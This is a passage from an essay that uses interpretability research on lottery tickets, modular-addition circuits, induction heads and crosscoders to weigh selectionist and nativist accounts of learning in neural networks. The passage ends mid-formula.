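It is less clear that the circles represent *numbers*. Power and colleagues point out that a network can't distinguish addition modulo *p* − 1 from multiplication modulo *p* when zero is left out. Modulo 7, for example, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Dividing 3² = 9 by 7 leaves 2, and dividing 3³ = 27 by 7 leaves 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 gives 12, which leaves 5, and 3⁵ also leaves 5, so multiplying the numbers adds their exponents. The multiplication table is therefore an addition table for exponents with the symbols renamed. A network that learned it might be representing the numbers or their exponents,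 and nothing in its training would favor one description over the other.

Addition alone leaves a similar ambiguity. Doubling every number modulo 7 turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 3 + 1 = 4, which is also true, and every other entry in the addition table stays true as well. So nothing in the table marks 1 as the unit from which the other numbers are built. The network can also do the task without representing that 6 is greater than 5 or that six dots outnumber five, facts that are central to what people mean by number.

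The network seems to represent something itself, unlike an adding machine, which only computes while the people who label its inputs supply the meaning. The network's states match the structure of the task, in that a rotation for *a* followed by a rotation for *b* equals the rotation for their sum, and training produced those states because this match yields right answers. Under infotel semantics, that is enough for them to represent something. The best candidate is a position in a cycle of 113, which fits hours on a clock or seats around a table as well as it fits numbers.

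## Lottery tickets: does training select or build?

The circles in Nanda and colleagues' addition network grew out of random weights over thousands of training steps. A selectionist would deny that training built them, because selectionism holds that learning only picks out and strengthens structures that already exist. If selectionists are right about neural networks, a nativist can accept every observation of a feature forming and reply that the network had the feature all along, only weakly or among many competing features.

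### From antibodies to brains

Selectionism about the mind came from immunology. Immunologists once thought that a foreign molecule acts as a template from which the body makes a matching antibody. They later found that the body already makes a huge variety of antibodies, and that the foreign molecule increases production of those that happen to fit it.

Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist who proposed a theory of this kind, compared it with a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. The puzzle is that nobody can search for what they already know, because they have it, or for what they don't know, because they wouldn't know what to look for. Socrates concludes that learning is recollection. In a 1966 passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Niels K. Jerne Quotes*, Jerne likewise concluded that the ability to make an antibody cannot come from outside, so it must already be there. Fodor argues similarly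 that a learner cannot test a hypothesis it cannot yet represent.

Jerne also noticed that biologists had repeatedly replaced theories of instruction with theories of selection, first for species and later for bacterial resistance and enzymes. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection* quotes him suggesting that the same might happen for the nervous system, and that "perhaps learning is not learning either".

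Jean-Pierre Changeux and Gerald Edelman developed selectionist theories of the brain. In these theories, as Quartz and Sejnowski describe them in *The neural basis of cognitive development* (1997), the growing brain first produces an excess of "prerepresentations", and competition then eliminates the less useful ones. The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini took the idea furthest, arguing in 1989 that there is no such thing as learning in the traditional sense, in which the environment instructs the mind.

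Quartz and Sejnowski defended the opposite view, neural constructivism. They argued that activity from the environment guides the growth of neural circuits and so adds to what the brain can represent. Part of the dispute was over how the density of synapses, the connections between neurons, changes during development. In 1986 Pasko Rakic and colleagues found that synaptic density in several areas of the monkey cortex peaked at two to four months and then fell steeply, as selectionists would expect. But a later count in the prefrontal cortex, with a larger sample, found no decline until puberty. Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene (1997) replied that all of Quartz and Sejnowski's neural data were compatible with several overlapping stages of overproduction and selection, though a theory that allows so many stages would be hard to refute by counting synapses.

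The dispute gives two useful conditions for calling a process selection. First, the variants must exist before the environment acts on them. *Four Ways from Universal to Particular* (2014) stresses that they must actually exist, as antibodies do when they circulate in low concentration, and not merely be possible. Second, the environment must choose among the variants without directing how they form. Quartz and Sejnowski hold that development directed by the environment is not selectionist. Natural selection can still produce new structures over many generations because mutation keeps supplying variants, but this doesn't help the nativist, who needs a repertoire that is complete at the start.

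Ordinary network training partly fits both views. Quartz and Sejnowski's constructive learner adds units as it learns, whereas most networks keep the same units, so in their terms training only searches a fixed space of hypotheses. Yet gradient descent moves every weight in a direction that depends on the network's errors, which looks much more like directed growth than elimination. To decide between the two descriptions, we need to know what the network contained before training.

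### Winning tickets

The best-known evidence for selection in networks comes from pruning, which means removing weights from a trained network. Engineers had long known that they could often remove over 90% of the weights without losing accuracy. But when they trained the smaller network from scratch, it was usually less accurate. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found a way to train the smaller network without this loss of accuracy.

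1. They gave a network random initial weights and trained it.
2. They removed the weights that had ended up closest to zero.
3. They reset each remaining weight to its own initial value.
4. They trained this smaller network.

Frankle and Carbin usually repeated the cycle many times, removing a small share of the remaining weights in each round. The smaller networks often learned faster than the full one and reached higher accuracy. Frankle and Carbin called them winning tickets because, by chance, their initial weights trained well. The first network in the table classified handwritten digits, and the others classified the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

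| Network | Weights in full network | Share kept at best accuracy | Gain in accuracy over full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 13.5% | 0.3 points |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 4.6% | 3.4 points |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 11.1% | 3.5 points |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 26.4% | 3.3 points |

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's connections but gave them new random weights. With 21% of Lenet's weights left, the original ticket reached its lowest loss on held-out data 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The control's accuracy fell below the full network's when about 21% of the weights remained, while the ticket's did not until only 2.9% remained. Networks with randomly chosen connections also learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy as they became sparser. A ticket's success therefore depends both on which connections remain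 and on their initial values.

Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights. This would be a form of selection, but they presented the conjecture as untested. Their experiment shows that a subset of the weights can learn the task on its own, but the full network might have learned it in some other way.

When Frankle and Carbin examined whether winning weights start close to their final values, they found that these weights moved further in training than the others did. A ticket's initial values are therefore a good place to start learning from, but they aren't close to the values the network ends up with.

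### When the lottery is not at step 0

The method worked less well on larger networks. VGG-19, an image-recognition network with 20 million weights, gave no winning tickets at its usual learning rate, and resetting the weights to their initial values worked no better than drawing new ones. Frankle and Carbin found tickets only after adding a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero over the first 10,000 steps. They could not find tickets in another network, ResNet-18, at the usual rate even with a warmup.

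Later researchers often got better results by resetting the weights to a checkpoint from slightly after the start. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) counts this technique, called rewinding, among the leading ways to find tickets. By that checkpoint, training on some of the data has already changed the weights, so the ticket's starting values are partly learned. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, note that rewinding weakens the idea that a ticket is just a lucky set of initial values. Early training can move the network into a more stable region, and the ticket may preserve access to it.

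A selectionist can answer that training still selects among variants, but only after a short period of training has prepared them. Nativism, however, requires the variants to exist before any learning, and rewinding provides no evidence that they do.

Choosing the connections at step 0, without first training the full network, has also proved difficult. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* reports that the fast methods, which score each weight by its estimated importance, lose accuracy as they remove more weights and fail basic sanity checks. The usual evidence for a ticket at step 0 therefore depends on choosing the connections after seeing how training turned out, although the initial weights may still contain the information needed to choose them.

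### Finding a network without training its weights

A stronger version of the hypothesis leaves the weights untrained. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues searched for subnetworks that perform well with their random weights unchanged. Their algorithm gives each weight a score and runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights. Gradient descent adjusts only the scores. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reports that they found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 at classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images.

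Eran Malach and colleagues proved in the same year that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network. Ankit Pensia and colleagues then showed that the random network needs to be only twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target's size. Their proof relies on a fact about sums of random numbers. Take six weights drawn at random between −1 and 1:

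0.83, −0.57, 0.31, −0.22, 0.64, −0.95

By keeping some of them and removing the rest, one can get close to many different targets.

| Target weight | Weights kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83, 0.64, −0.95 | 0.52 |
| −0.30 | 0.64, −0.95 | −0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.83, 0.64, −0.57, −0.22 | 0.68 |

Six weights have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and each additional weight doubles that number, so a few more weights bring the closest subset sum much nearer to any target. To imitate a network, the proof replaces each connection with a bundle of random routes through an extra layer. Pruning then keeps the routes in each bundle whose strengths add up to the weight of the connection they replace.

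### One mask among 2ⁿ

A mask is a choice of which weights to keep. A network with *n* weights has 2ⁿ masks, and the proofs guarantee that in a large enough network, some of them closely approximate the desired trained network. A selectionist can describe pruning as pure selection because it only removes weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

The problem with this description is that the mask contains about as much information as what it selects. In the example, choosing which of the six weights to keep takes 6 bits. Specifying a target between −1 and 1 to within 0.02 means choosing one of 50 intervals, which takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. On Rule and Piantadosi's measure, the random weights supply essentially none of the target, much as the word processor with an ordinary keyboard supplies almost none of *The Hobbit*. The same random network also contains subnetworks that recognize birds, that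 mistake birds for trucks and that give every picture an arbitrary label.

Masks also fail the condition that the variants must be actual. An antibody in low concentration already binds its target, though rarely. But while all six weights in the example are active, the unit multiplies its input by their total, 0.04. The sum of the three weights the mask keeps, 0.52, has no effect until someone removes the other three. A subnetwork inside a random network is therefore only a possible network, although all its parts are present, and picking it out is closer to construction than to selection.

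Frankle and Carbin's tickets are a less extreme case, because the weights that are kept are then trained. Still, there are about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to keep 3.6% of Lenet's 266,000 weights, so specifying one mask takes up to 60,000 bits. Many masks would probably work equally well, so picking a good one takes fewer bits. Some of the information comes from the initial weights, since a weight that starts large is more likely to end large. The rest comes from the training data, through the training before each round of pruning.

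### What a small ticket preserves

Bebchuk and Shavit examined tickets in networks simple enough to interpret directly, some with only 16 hidden units. The networks learned to detect whether an input satisfies a formula made of four-part clauses, such as "A and B and C and D, or E and F and G and H". After training, a unit that counts in favor of the formula typically responds positively to all four variables of a clause, while a unit that counts against it typically responds positively to one and negatively to the other three. They call these sign patterns codes, and measured how far a unit was from a code by counting how many of its four responses had the wrong sign or were too weak.

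The places that winning tickets preserved were already close to their final codes at step 0. Training strengthened some of the nearby patterns and discarded others, most often on units that had patterns for several clauses. Training therefore seems to select from rough versions of the codes that were already present at initialization.

However, a random pattern can easily be near a code. If each of the four signs is a coin flip, the chance of at most one wrong sign is 5/16 for the all-positive code. It is 11/16 for the other code, which has four versions because any of the four variables can be the positive one. So a draft of this kind contains very little information about the formula.

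Removing weights also created codes that the random network did not contain. In one run, Bebchuk and Shavit kept a quarter of the weights and reset them to their initial values. The number of codes jumped, because each response is a sum over many weights and removing some changes the total. The network's accuracy was 85.6% before retraining and 96.3% afterward, compared with 97.8% for the full trained network.

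Retraining often put the code for a clause on a different unit from the one that first had it. In the same run, training moved one code from a unit that would otherwise have had four to a less crowded one. The ticket preserved a set of codes that could work together, though their exact places could change. Bebchuk and Shavit say that their account covers small networks computing logical formulas and that extending it to larger ones remains a research program.

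### Eleven waves in one neuron

Selectionists have a better case in modular addition. He and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one per number, and 23 output weights, one per possible answer. Given *x* and *y*, it adds the input weights for the two numbers, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and uses its output weights to raise or lower the score of each answer.

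Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, one for each frequency *k* from 1 to 11. For a neuron's input weights, the wave at frequency *k* is

*α* cos(2π*kj*/23 + *φ*),

where *j* is the number, *α* the wave's magnitude, and *φ* its phase, which sets where the wave peaks. The output weights have a wave at the same frequency with its own magnitude *β* and phase *ψ*. At step 0, every neuron is a random mixture of all 11 frequencies. After training, each neuron has essentially one, and its output phase is twice its input phase.

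The doubling follows from trigonometry. With *ω* = 2π*k*/23, the sum of the two input waves is

cos(*ωx* + *φ*) + cos(*ωy* + *φ*) = 2 cos(*ω*(*x* − *y*)/2) cos(*ω*(*x* + *y*)/2 + *φ*).

Squaring this produces a wave in *x* + *y* with phase 2*φ*. If the output phase *ψ* is also 2*φ*, the neuron raises the score of the answer *j* = *x* + *y*. With other output phases, it helps less or favors wrong answers. The misalignment of a frequency is therefore *D* = 2*φ* − *ψ*.

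He and colleagues derived how each frequency changes while the weights are small. Here *p* is the modulus, 23 in the experiment:

d*α*/d*t* ≈ 2*pαβ* cos *D*

d*β*/d*t* ≈ *pα*² cos *D*

d*D*/d*t* ≈ −*p*(4*β* − *α*²/*β*) sin *D*

The first two equations imply that a well-aligned wave grows and that larger waves grow faster. A wave more than 90° out of alignment shrinks at first. The third equation shows that *D* moves toward zero, so training also improves the alignment. No frequency appears in another's equations, so the frequencies compete only on how fast they grow and don't affect one another.

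Small leads grow quickly in such a race. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are perfectly aligned, with *α* = √2*β* in both, and their output magnitudes start at 1.1 and 1.0 in some tiny unit. The equations then reduce to d*β*/d*t* = 2*pβ*² for each frequency. When the larger magnitude reaches 11, the smaller is at 5.5, and when the larger reaches 110, the smaller is only at 10.

He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate. The result holds with a probability that approaches 1 as *p* grows. The proof assumes that the neurons square their inputs, that the network trains on the full addition table in infinitely small steps, and that the initial weights are very small. It doesn't cover unequal magnitudes, so the evidence that a larger initial magnitude helps comes from their simulations.

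The main experiments used ReLU, a more standard nonlinear function that replaces negative totals with zero. Each neuron again ended with one dominant frequency, but with ReLU the frequencies are not completely separate. When He and colleagues started each neuron with a single frequency, weak waves that were absent at step 0 later appeared at multiples of that frequency.

### Does a component count as a variant?

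This case meets the two conditions for selection better than masks do. Each wave is more than a possibility, because it affects its own growth while the others are present. Training also changes the winning wave's shape only a little. If the misalignments are random, the best-aligned of the 11 waves starts on average 15° from perfect alignment. A selectionist could fairly say that the neuron began with a faint version of what it became.

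The objection is that every list of numbers has these components, whatever the numbers measure. Twenty-three grocery prices also split exactly into a constant and 11 waves, but that doesn't show that the prices represent positions on a circle. A component at frequency *k* is a coordinate, like a point's distance north or east of the corner of a map.

Suppose someone shuffles the names of the 23 numbers and trains a network from the same initial weights on the shuffled addition table. By the same equations, each neuron would end up with a wave that follows the new order. Its initial weights already had components at those waves, because the list of weights splits exactly into waves for any ordering of the numbers. There are 23!/22 ≈ 10²¹ different tables of this kind, and the initial weights have components for all of them. Identifying the actual table takes about 70 bits of information, which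 must come from the training examples, as it did in Zhong and Andreas's frozen transformers.

The selectionist's best reply is that the immune system also has antibodies for countless molecules it will never meet, and this doesn't make its response to a particular one any less selective. In the equations of He and colleagues, the waves even have something like an antibody's weak initial fit. Both growth rates are slopes of the same quantity, *pα*²*β* cos *D*, which measures how much a frequency favors the right answer on average. For a well-aligned wave, this quantity is slightly above zero at step 0, which is why training amplifies the wave.

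This reply shows that training selects something real, but not that what it selects is a representation. An antibody can bind its target on its own, but a wave at step 0 shares its neuron with ten others. About half of the waves across the network push toward wrong answers, so their small effects largely cancel. In one of He and colleagues' runs, the untrained network got about 5% of new sums right, close to the 4.3% expected from guessing. The network does not yet use the wave to find the sum. In the terms used for NETtalk, the wave is an available direction with a slight initial advantage, and training has to turn it into a used representation.

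### Biasing the outcome and containing it

Selectionists can claim that initialization biases what a network learns, or that it already contains what the network learns. The evidence for bias is strong. In He and colleagues' network, the initial phases largely determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. In Frankle and Carbin's heavily pruned networks, whether a network learns the task well or badly depends on its initial values.

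But the bias often concerns which part of the network does which job. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies that are equally likely to win, each frequency wins in about 47 neurons. Another random draw would assign different neurons to each frequency, but the network would still cover all 11. Similarly, NETtalk networks with unrelated weights arrived at nearly the same grouping of letters and sounds. When a network learns only a few of the possible frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues' did, the initial draw may also affect which ones it learns.

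The particular initial weights seem to matter most when a network has few weights to spare. Frankle and Carbin confirmed an earlier finding that VGG-19 can still match the full network after losing up to 80% of its weights and having the rest reset to new random values before training. The original values became important only when they pruned further. They suggest that large networks are easier to train because they contain more potential winning tickets. If that is right, a large network learns reliably because almost any random initial weights will do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its success depends on starting with the right structures.

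The claim that initialization contains the outcome of training is either trivial or unsupported. If it means that some mask would turn the random weights into the right network, or that the right wave has a nonzero component, it is trivial, because the same is true of outcomes that training never produces. If it means that the network has its later representations at step 0 and training only selects among them, none of these experiments supports it. Even in the race between frequencies, which is the case most like selection, the candidates do not represent anything at the start. A selectionist account of how the weights develop can therefore be correct without supporting Fodor's claim that the learner already has the concepts.

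## Induction heads: a mechanism that appears abruptly

The waves that came to dominate the neurons He and colleagues studied each had a slight effect from step 0, which gave training something to amplify. Language models develop a circuit that is harder to explain this way, because its parts do little until they work together. The circuit copies earlier text. After "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text, for example, the circuit makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation the next time "Mrs" appears. In general, it completes [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever tokens A and B are.

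### How the two heads work together

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The values contain the information that the head moves, and the queries and keys determine which positions it comes from. The product *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ is a score for how well the key at position *j* matches the query at position *i*. The head converts the scores for position *i* into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to *e* raised to the score. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at position *i*.

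Copying a repeated sequence takes two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream, so every position has a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, computes its query from the current token, its keys from these records and its values from the tokens themselves. Suppose each word is one token and the network has just read "Mrs Dursley met Mrs". The query from the second "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley", because the record there is "Mrs". The induction head therefore attends to "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

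| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Matches the query "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | No |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | Yes |
| 3 | met | Dursley | No |
| 4 | Mrs | met | No |

If the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, position 2 gets *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 3) ≈ 98% of the attention. The head copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word.

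Researchers call this arrangement K-composition, because the later head computes its keys from the earlier head's output. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this, since its keys contain no information about the preceding token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also reports evidence of a second method in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In this method, the first head finds earlier copies of the current token and fetches their positions, and the induction head's query moves each position forward by one.

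### A bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from a one-layer model with only attention heads to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorized word pairs don't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise the score of the token it attends to.

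They also measured in-context learning, which they defined as a network predicting later tokens better because it has more text to go on. Their score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. A 0.4-nat difference means that the network typically gives the right token about *e*^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there. In the small models, this happened at 1 to 3 billion tokens. Ordinary one-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

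Individual predictions changed as expected. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had occurred before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The shared timing could still have another cause. Perhaps networks learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are just one result. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a position's key with the key before it:

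new *k*ⱼ = *s k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Training sets *s*, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. With these "smeared keys", a head no longer needs a previous-token head to supply the record. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this experiment matters because removing a head from a finished model tests whether the model needs it then, but not whether the head's formation produced the ability. The change is not entirely specific to induction heads, however, since information about the preceding token could help a network in other ways, such as recognizing common phrases.

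The causal evidence is strongest for small models with only attention layers. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from these models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Removing the heads from small models that also had MLP layers reduced in-context learning, but interactions between the two kinds of layer make the heads' exact contribution hard to determine.

For the large models, Olsson and colleagues did no such removals and had only about 15 checkpoints per model. Their evidence there is timing, similar curves and some examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also matched words across English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented sorting task. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do much of the in-context learning in large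 models, but they don't establish it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites later work in which Yin and Steinhardt attribute learning tasks from a few examples to a different set of heads.

### Parts that are useless alone

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated this suddenness by controlling parts of the circuit during training. Their two-layer networks saw two handwritten characters, each with a label, and then had to label a third character that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so a network could succeed only by looking back at the labeled examples. For a long time, it only chose between the two labels in the sequence and got about 50% right. Then its accuracy rose to 99.99%, and it also handled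 characters it had never seen.

Their method, called clamping, holds selected activations at the values a working circuit would give them, from the first training step onward, while the rest of the network learns. With nothing clamped, the sudden drop in the loss lasted about 200,000 iterations. When the researchers clamped the previous-token step, it lasted about 75,000. When they clamped everything except the copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly from the start.

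Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token record, the match between query and key, and the copying of the result. Each develops smoothly when the other two are in place. Adding more characters to the data slowed the matching, and more labels slowed the copying.

A simplified version of their toy model shows why this produces a jump. Its output is the product of three weights, *abc*, which all start at 0.1, and the target is 1. Under gradient descent on the loss ½(1 − *abc*)², *a* grows at the rate *bc*(1 − *abc*), which is tiny while *b* and *c* are small. The product takes 5 units of time to go from 0.001 to 0.008 and about 3 more to reach 0.125, but then less than 1.5 to reach 0.73. With *b* and *c* fixed at 1, *a* reaches 0.73 in 1.2 units with no plateau. As in modular addition, the jump in behavior follows steady changes inside the network.

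### Stages in the loss landscape

Clamping requires researchers to know the circuit in advance. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for stages without that knowledge. They used singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe for models in which many settings of the weights do equally well.

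Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, *λ*. Take the weights near a solution whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum, and let *V*(*ε*) be the volume they fill. For small *ε*, apart from a logarithmic factor,

*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c ε*^*λ*,

where *c* is a constant. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the region is a disk with an area of π*ε*, so *λ* = 1. If the loss is *w*₁² alone, *w*₂ can change freely. The region is then a strip of width 2√*ε*, and *λ* = ½. Making *ε* a hundred times smaller leaves 1/100 of the disk but 1/10 of the strip. A low coefficient therefore means that the weights can vary in many ways without harm, and one can read it as a measure of how simple the solution is.

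The theory predicts sudden changes in a Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they fit the data. After *n* examples, such a learner favors the region with the lowest value of approximately

*nL* + *λ* log *n*,

where *L* is the loss. Suppose one solution has a coefficient 50 lower than another's but a loss 0.01 higher. The learner prefers the simpler solution until *n* reaches about 54,500. Its odds then swing from ten to one for that solution to ten to one against it within about 500 examples. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so Hoogland and colleagues treat this only as a motivating analogy.

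They estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters by randomly varying the weights around each checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rose. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the estimate leveled off, and checked what the model had learned in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

| Steps | Main change |
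|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Uses position and learns common phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads and improves at in-context learning |
| After 17,000 | No major change identified |

During the second stage, the heads that would later make up the circuit began to use a shared part of the stream, before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. Attention to the previous token also increased in some first-layer heads, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that such heads may help with common phrases. If they do, the circuit's first part, which records the preceding token, was useful before the induction head began using that record for a different purpose. This would make the circuit's formation easier to explain.

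The title's claim that degeneracy "drives" development goes further than the evidence, since the paper leaves establishing a causal connection to future work. The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint usually isn't at one. The coefficient also fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and no existing theory explains why.

### Learned, triggered or selected?

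Induction heads need training data closely related to what they do, which counts against treating their sudden appearance as a case of triggering. *Patterning* (2026) reports that suppressing the repeated patterns in the training data almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving those patterns more weight produced stronger heads sooner, and often produced three heads instead of the one or two that formed in ordinary training.

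Aoyama and colleagues provide even better evidence against triggering. They trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities. *Frequency* is how often a token recurs after an earlier pair [A][B], and *reliability* is how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the numbers reversed. Both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1, but copying is usually right in the first and usually wrong in the second. On Weiskopf's account, a trigger only has to occur, yet the same number of repeated pairs led to induction heads only when the text was evidence that copying works.

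No particular set of training examples seems to trigger the jump. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds that the examples with the most influence on induction heads are spread evenly over training. Influential examples from before or after the jump could replace those from during it, and the heads kept developing even when 95% of the examples in that period were masked.

Aoyama and colleagues can even predict the jump before training starts. If each update uses *B* sequences of *C* tokens, induction heads appear after about

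574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

updates, regardless of the model's size. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

When Singh and colleagues let only one of their network's eight second-layer heads operate at a time, each head learned the task from the same initial weights. One head learned fastest on its own and became the strongest when all eight trained together. A selectionist can point to this head, since the initial weights probably gave it an advantage. The starting point affected which head performed the task, and how soon, but not whether the network could learn it.

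*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three larger language models, with roughly a billion parameters each, and found that some of the dominant induction heads later lost the induction pattern while other heads took over. The models kept their induction ability through these changes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training found the right structure at the start and strengthened it.

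The nativist can also cite Zhong and Andreas's finding that frozen random layers can support retrieval, a task much like induction. But as with addition, the layers did so only after training had adapted the embeddings to them.

### Does Fodor's argument cover mechanisms?

An induction head does not seem to represent the concept of repetition or induction. It applies a rule that the network does not explicitly represent. Training has added a way of processing tokens, and Fodor's argument may not apply to that.

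Fodor's first two premises are about hypotheses, which a learner has to represent before testing them. But a system can come to follow a procedure without representing it. And a learner that tests hypotheses must already have a procedure for doing so, which it can't have acquired by testing hypotheses. Fodor therefore has to assume some unlearned machinery. He also allowed that minds change through processes other than learning, such as triggering and locking. He could accept the results of all these experiments and reply that training changed how the network computes, which leaves open whether the network gained a concept.

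Transformers have a good deal of built-in machinery, including the comparison of queries with keys, the copying of values and the stacking of layers. Smeared keys build in one more step, and networks that have them acquire in-context learning sooner, as a nativist would expect of a better-equipped learner. But networks with the standard architecture have to learn that step in training, so some machinery that looks innate in one network is learned in another.

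The reply from mechanisms also protects the 1981 version of Fodor's argument better than the 1975 version. The 1981 version concerns primitive concepts, and a network can learn a new procedure without gaining a new primitive concept. The 1975 version rules out any gain in expressive power through learning, so a mechanism that adds a new way of combining representations would be a counterexample.

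### "The token before this one"

The best candidate for such an addition is the record that connects the two heads. Millière and Buckner compare the part of the stream that holds it to a variable in a computer program. One head can store any token there, and another head later reads it. They call this a non-content-specific computation, Shea's term for a procedure that applies in the same way whatever the contents are. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which gives about 4.3 billion ordered pairs. The same circuit can handle all of them, including pairs that never occurred in training.

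At step 0, the direction for each record is available, as every direction is. The stream may also carry some information about the preceding token, since a random head mixes traces of many earlier tokens. No later head uses those traces to find a match at this stage, but the induction head does after training.

A good test would be to change a record and check whether the induction head's attention changes to match. Replacing the record "Mrs" at position 2 of the example with "said" should make the head attend to that position when the current token is "said", and no longer when it is "Mrs". In the small attention-only models, researchers can predict this result from the weights, because the attention score compares the current token with the record. A record would be false if the first head attended to the wrong position. In the "Mrs Potter" mistake, by contrast, the records were correct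 and only the prediction was wrong.

The record is therefore a representation that the network uses and did not have at step 0, but it is probably not primitive. "Preceded by Mrs" contains the identity of a token that the network already represented, and changing that token changes what the record means. The new part is the relation "preceded by". The network did not assemble this relation from stored positions, because in Olsson and colleagues' models positional information affects only where heads attend and never enters the residual stream.

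The relation adds to what the network can represent. A network that tracked only which words had occurred could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". With a record of the word before each one, the first gives "bites, preceded by dog" and the second "bites, preceded by man". A nativist can answer, as with NETtalk and modular addition, that someone who had the tokens, their positions and enough logic could define the difference without any new representation. An outside observer with all these resources could do this, but the network at step 0 had no working means of combining them.

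It is harder to say whether the relation is a concept. The network marks it by where it stores a token, much as English marks the subject of "dog bites man" by its place in the sentence. That place is part of English grammar, not a fourth word, and a defender of Fodor could likewise treat the storage location as part of the network's grammar. This seems the more natural reading, and it implies that training added a way of combining representations but no new primitive. The case doesn't refute the 1981 argument, but the 1975 claim about expressive power is harder to defend.

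## Language-model features followed through pre-training

Researchers had to know what an induction head does before they could trace induction heads through training. They have no such knowledge of most features that form in a language model during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. SAEs can find candidate features without researchers knowing in advance what those features do, but each SAE has its own dictionary, so latent 500 in the dictionary for step 1,000 need not represent the same feature as latent 500 in the dictionary for step 2,000. Researchers therefore need a way to match features across checkpoints before they can say that a feature was already there at initialization.

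### One code and many decoders

One solution is to train a single SAE, called a crosscoder, on many checkpoints at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 to follow features across layers, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to follow features through training.

The crosscoder receives the activations that the same text produces at every checkpoint. For each token, it combines the activation vectors *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ from the *m* checkpoints into one list of strengths:

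*f* = *σ*(*W*₁*x*₁ + … + *W*ₘ*x*ₘ + *c*)

Here *σ* sets weak values to zero. The crosscoder then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations with a separate set of directions:

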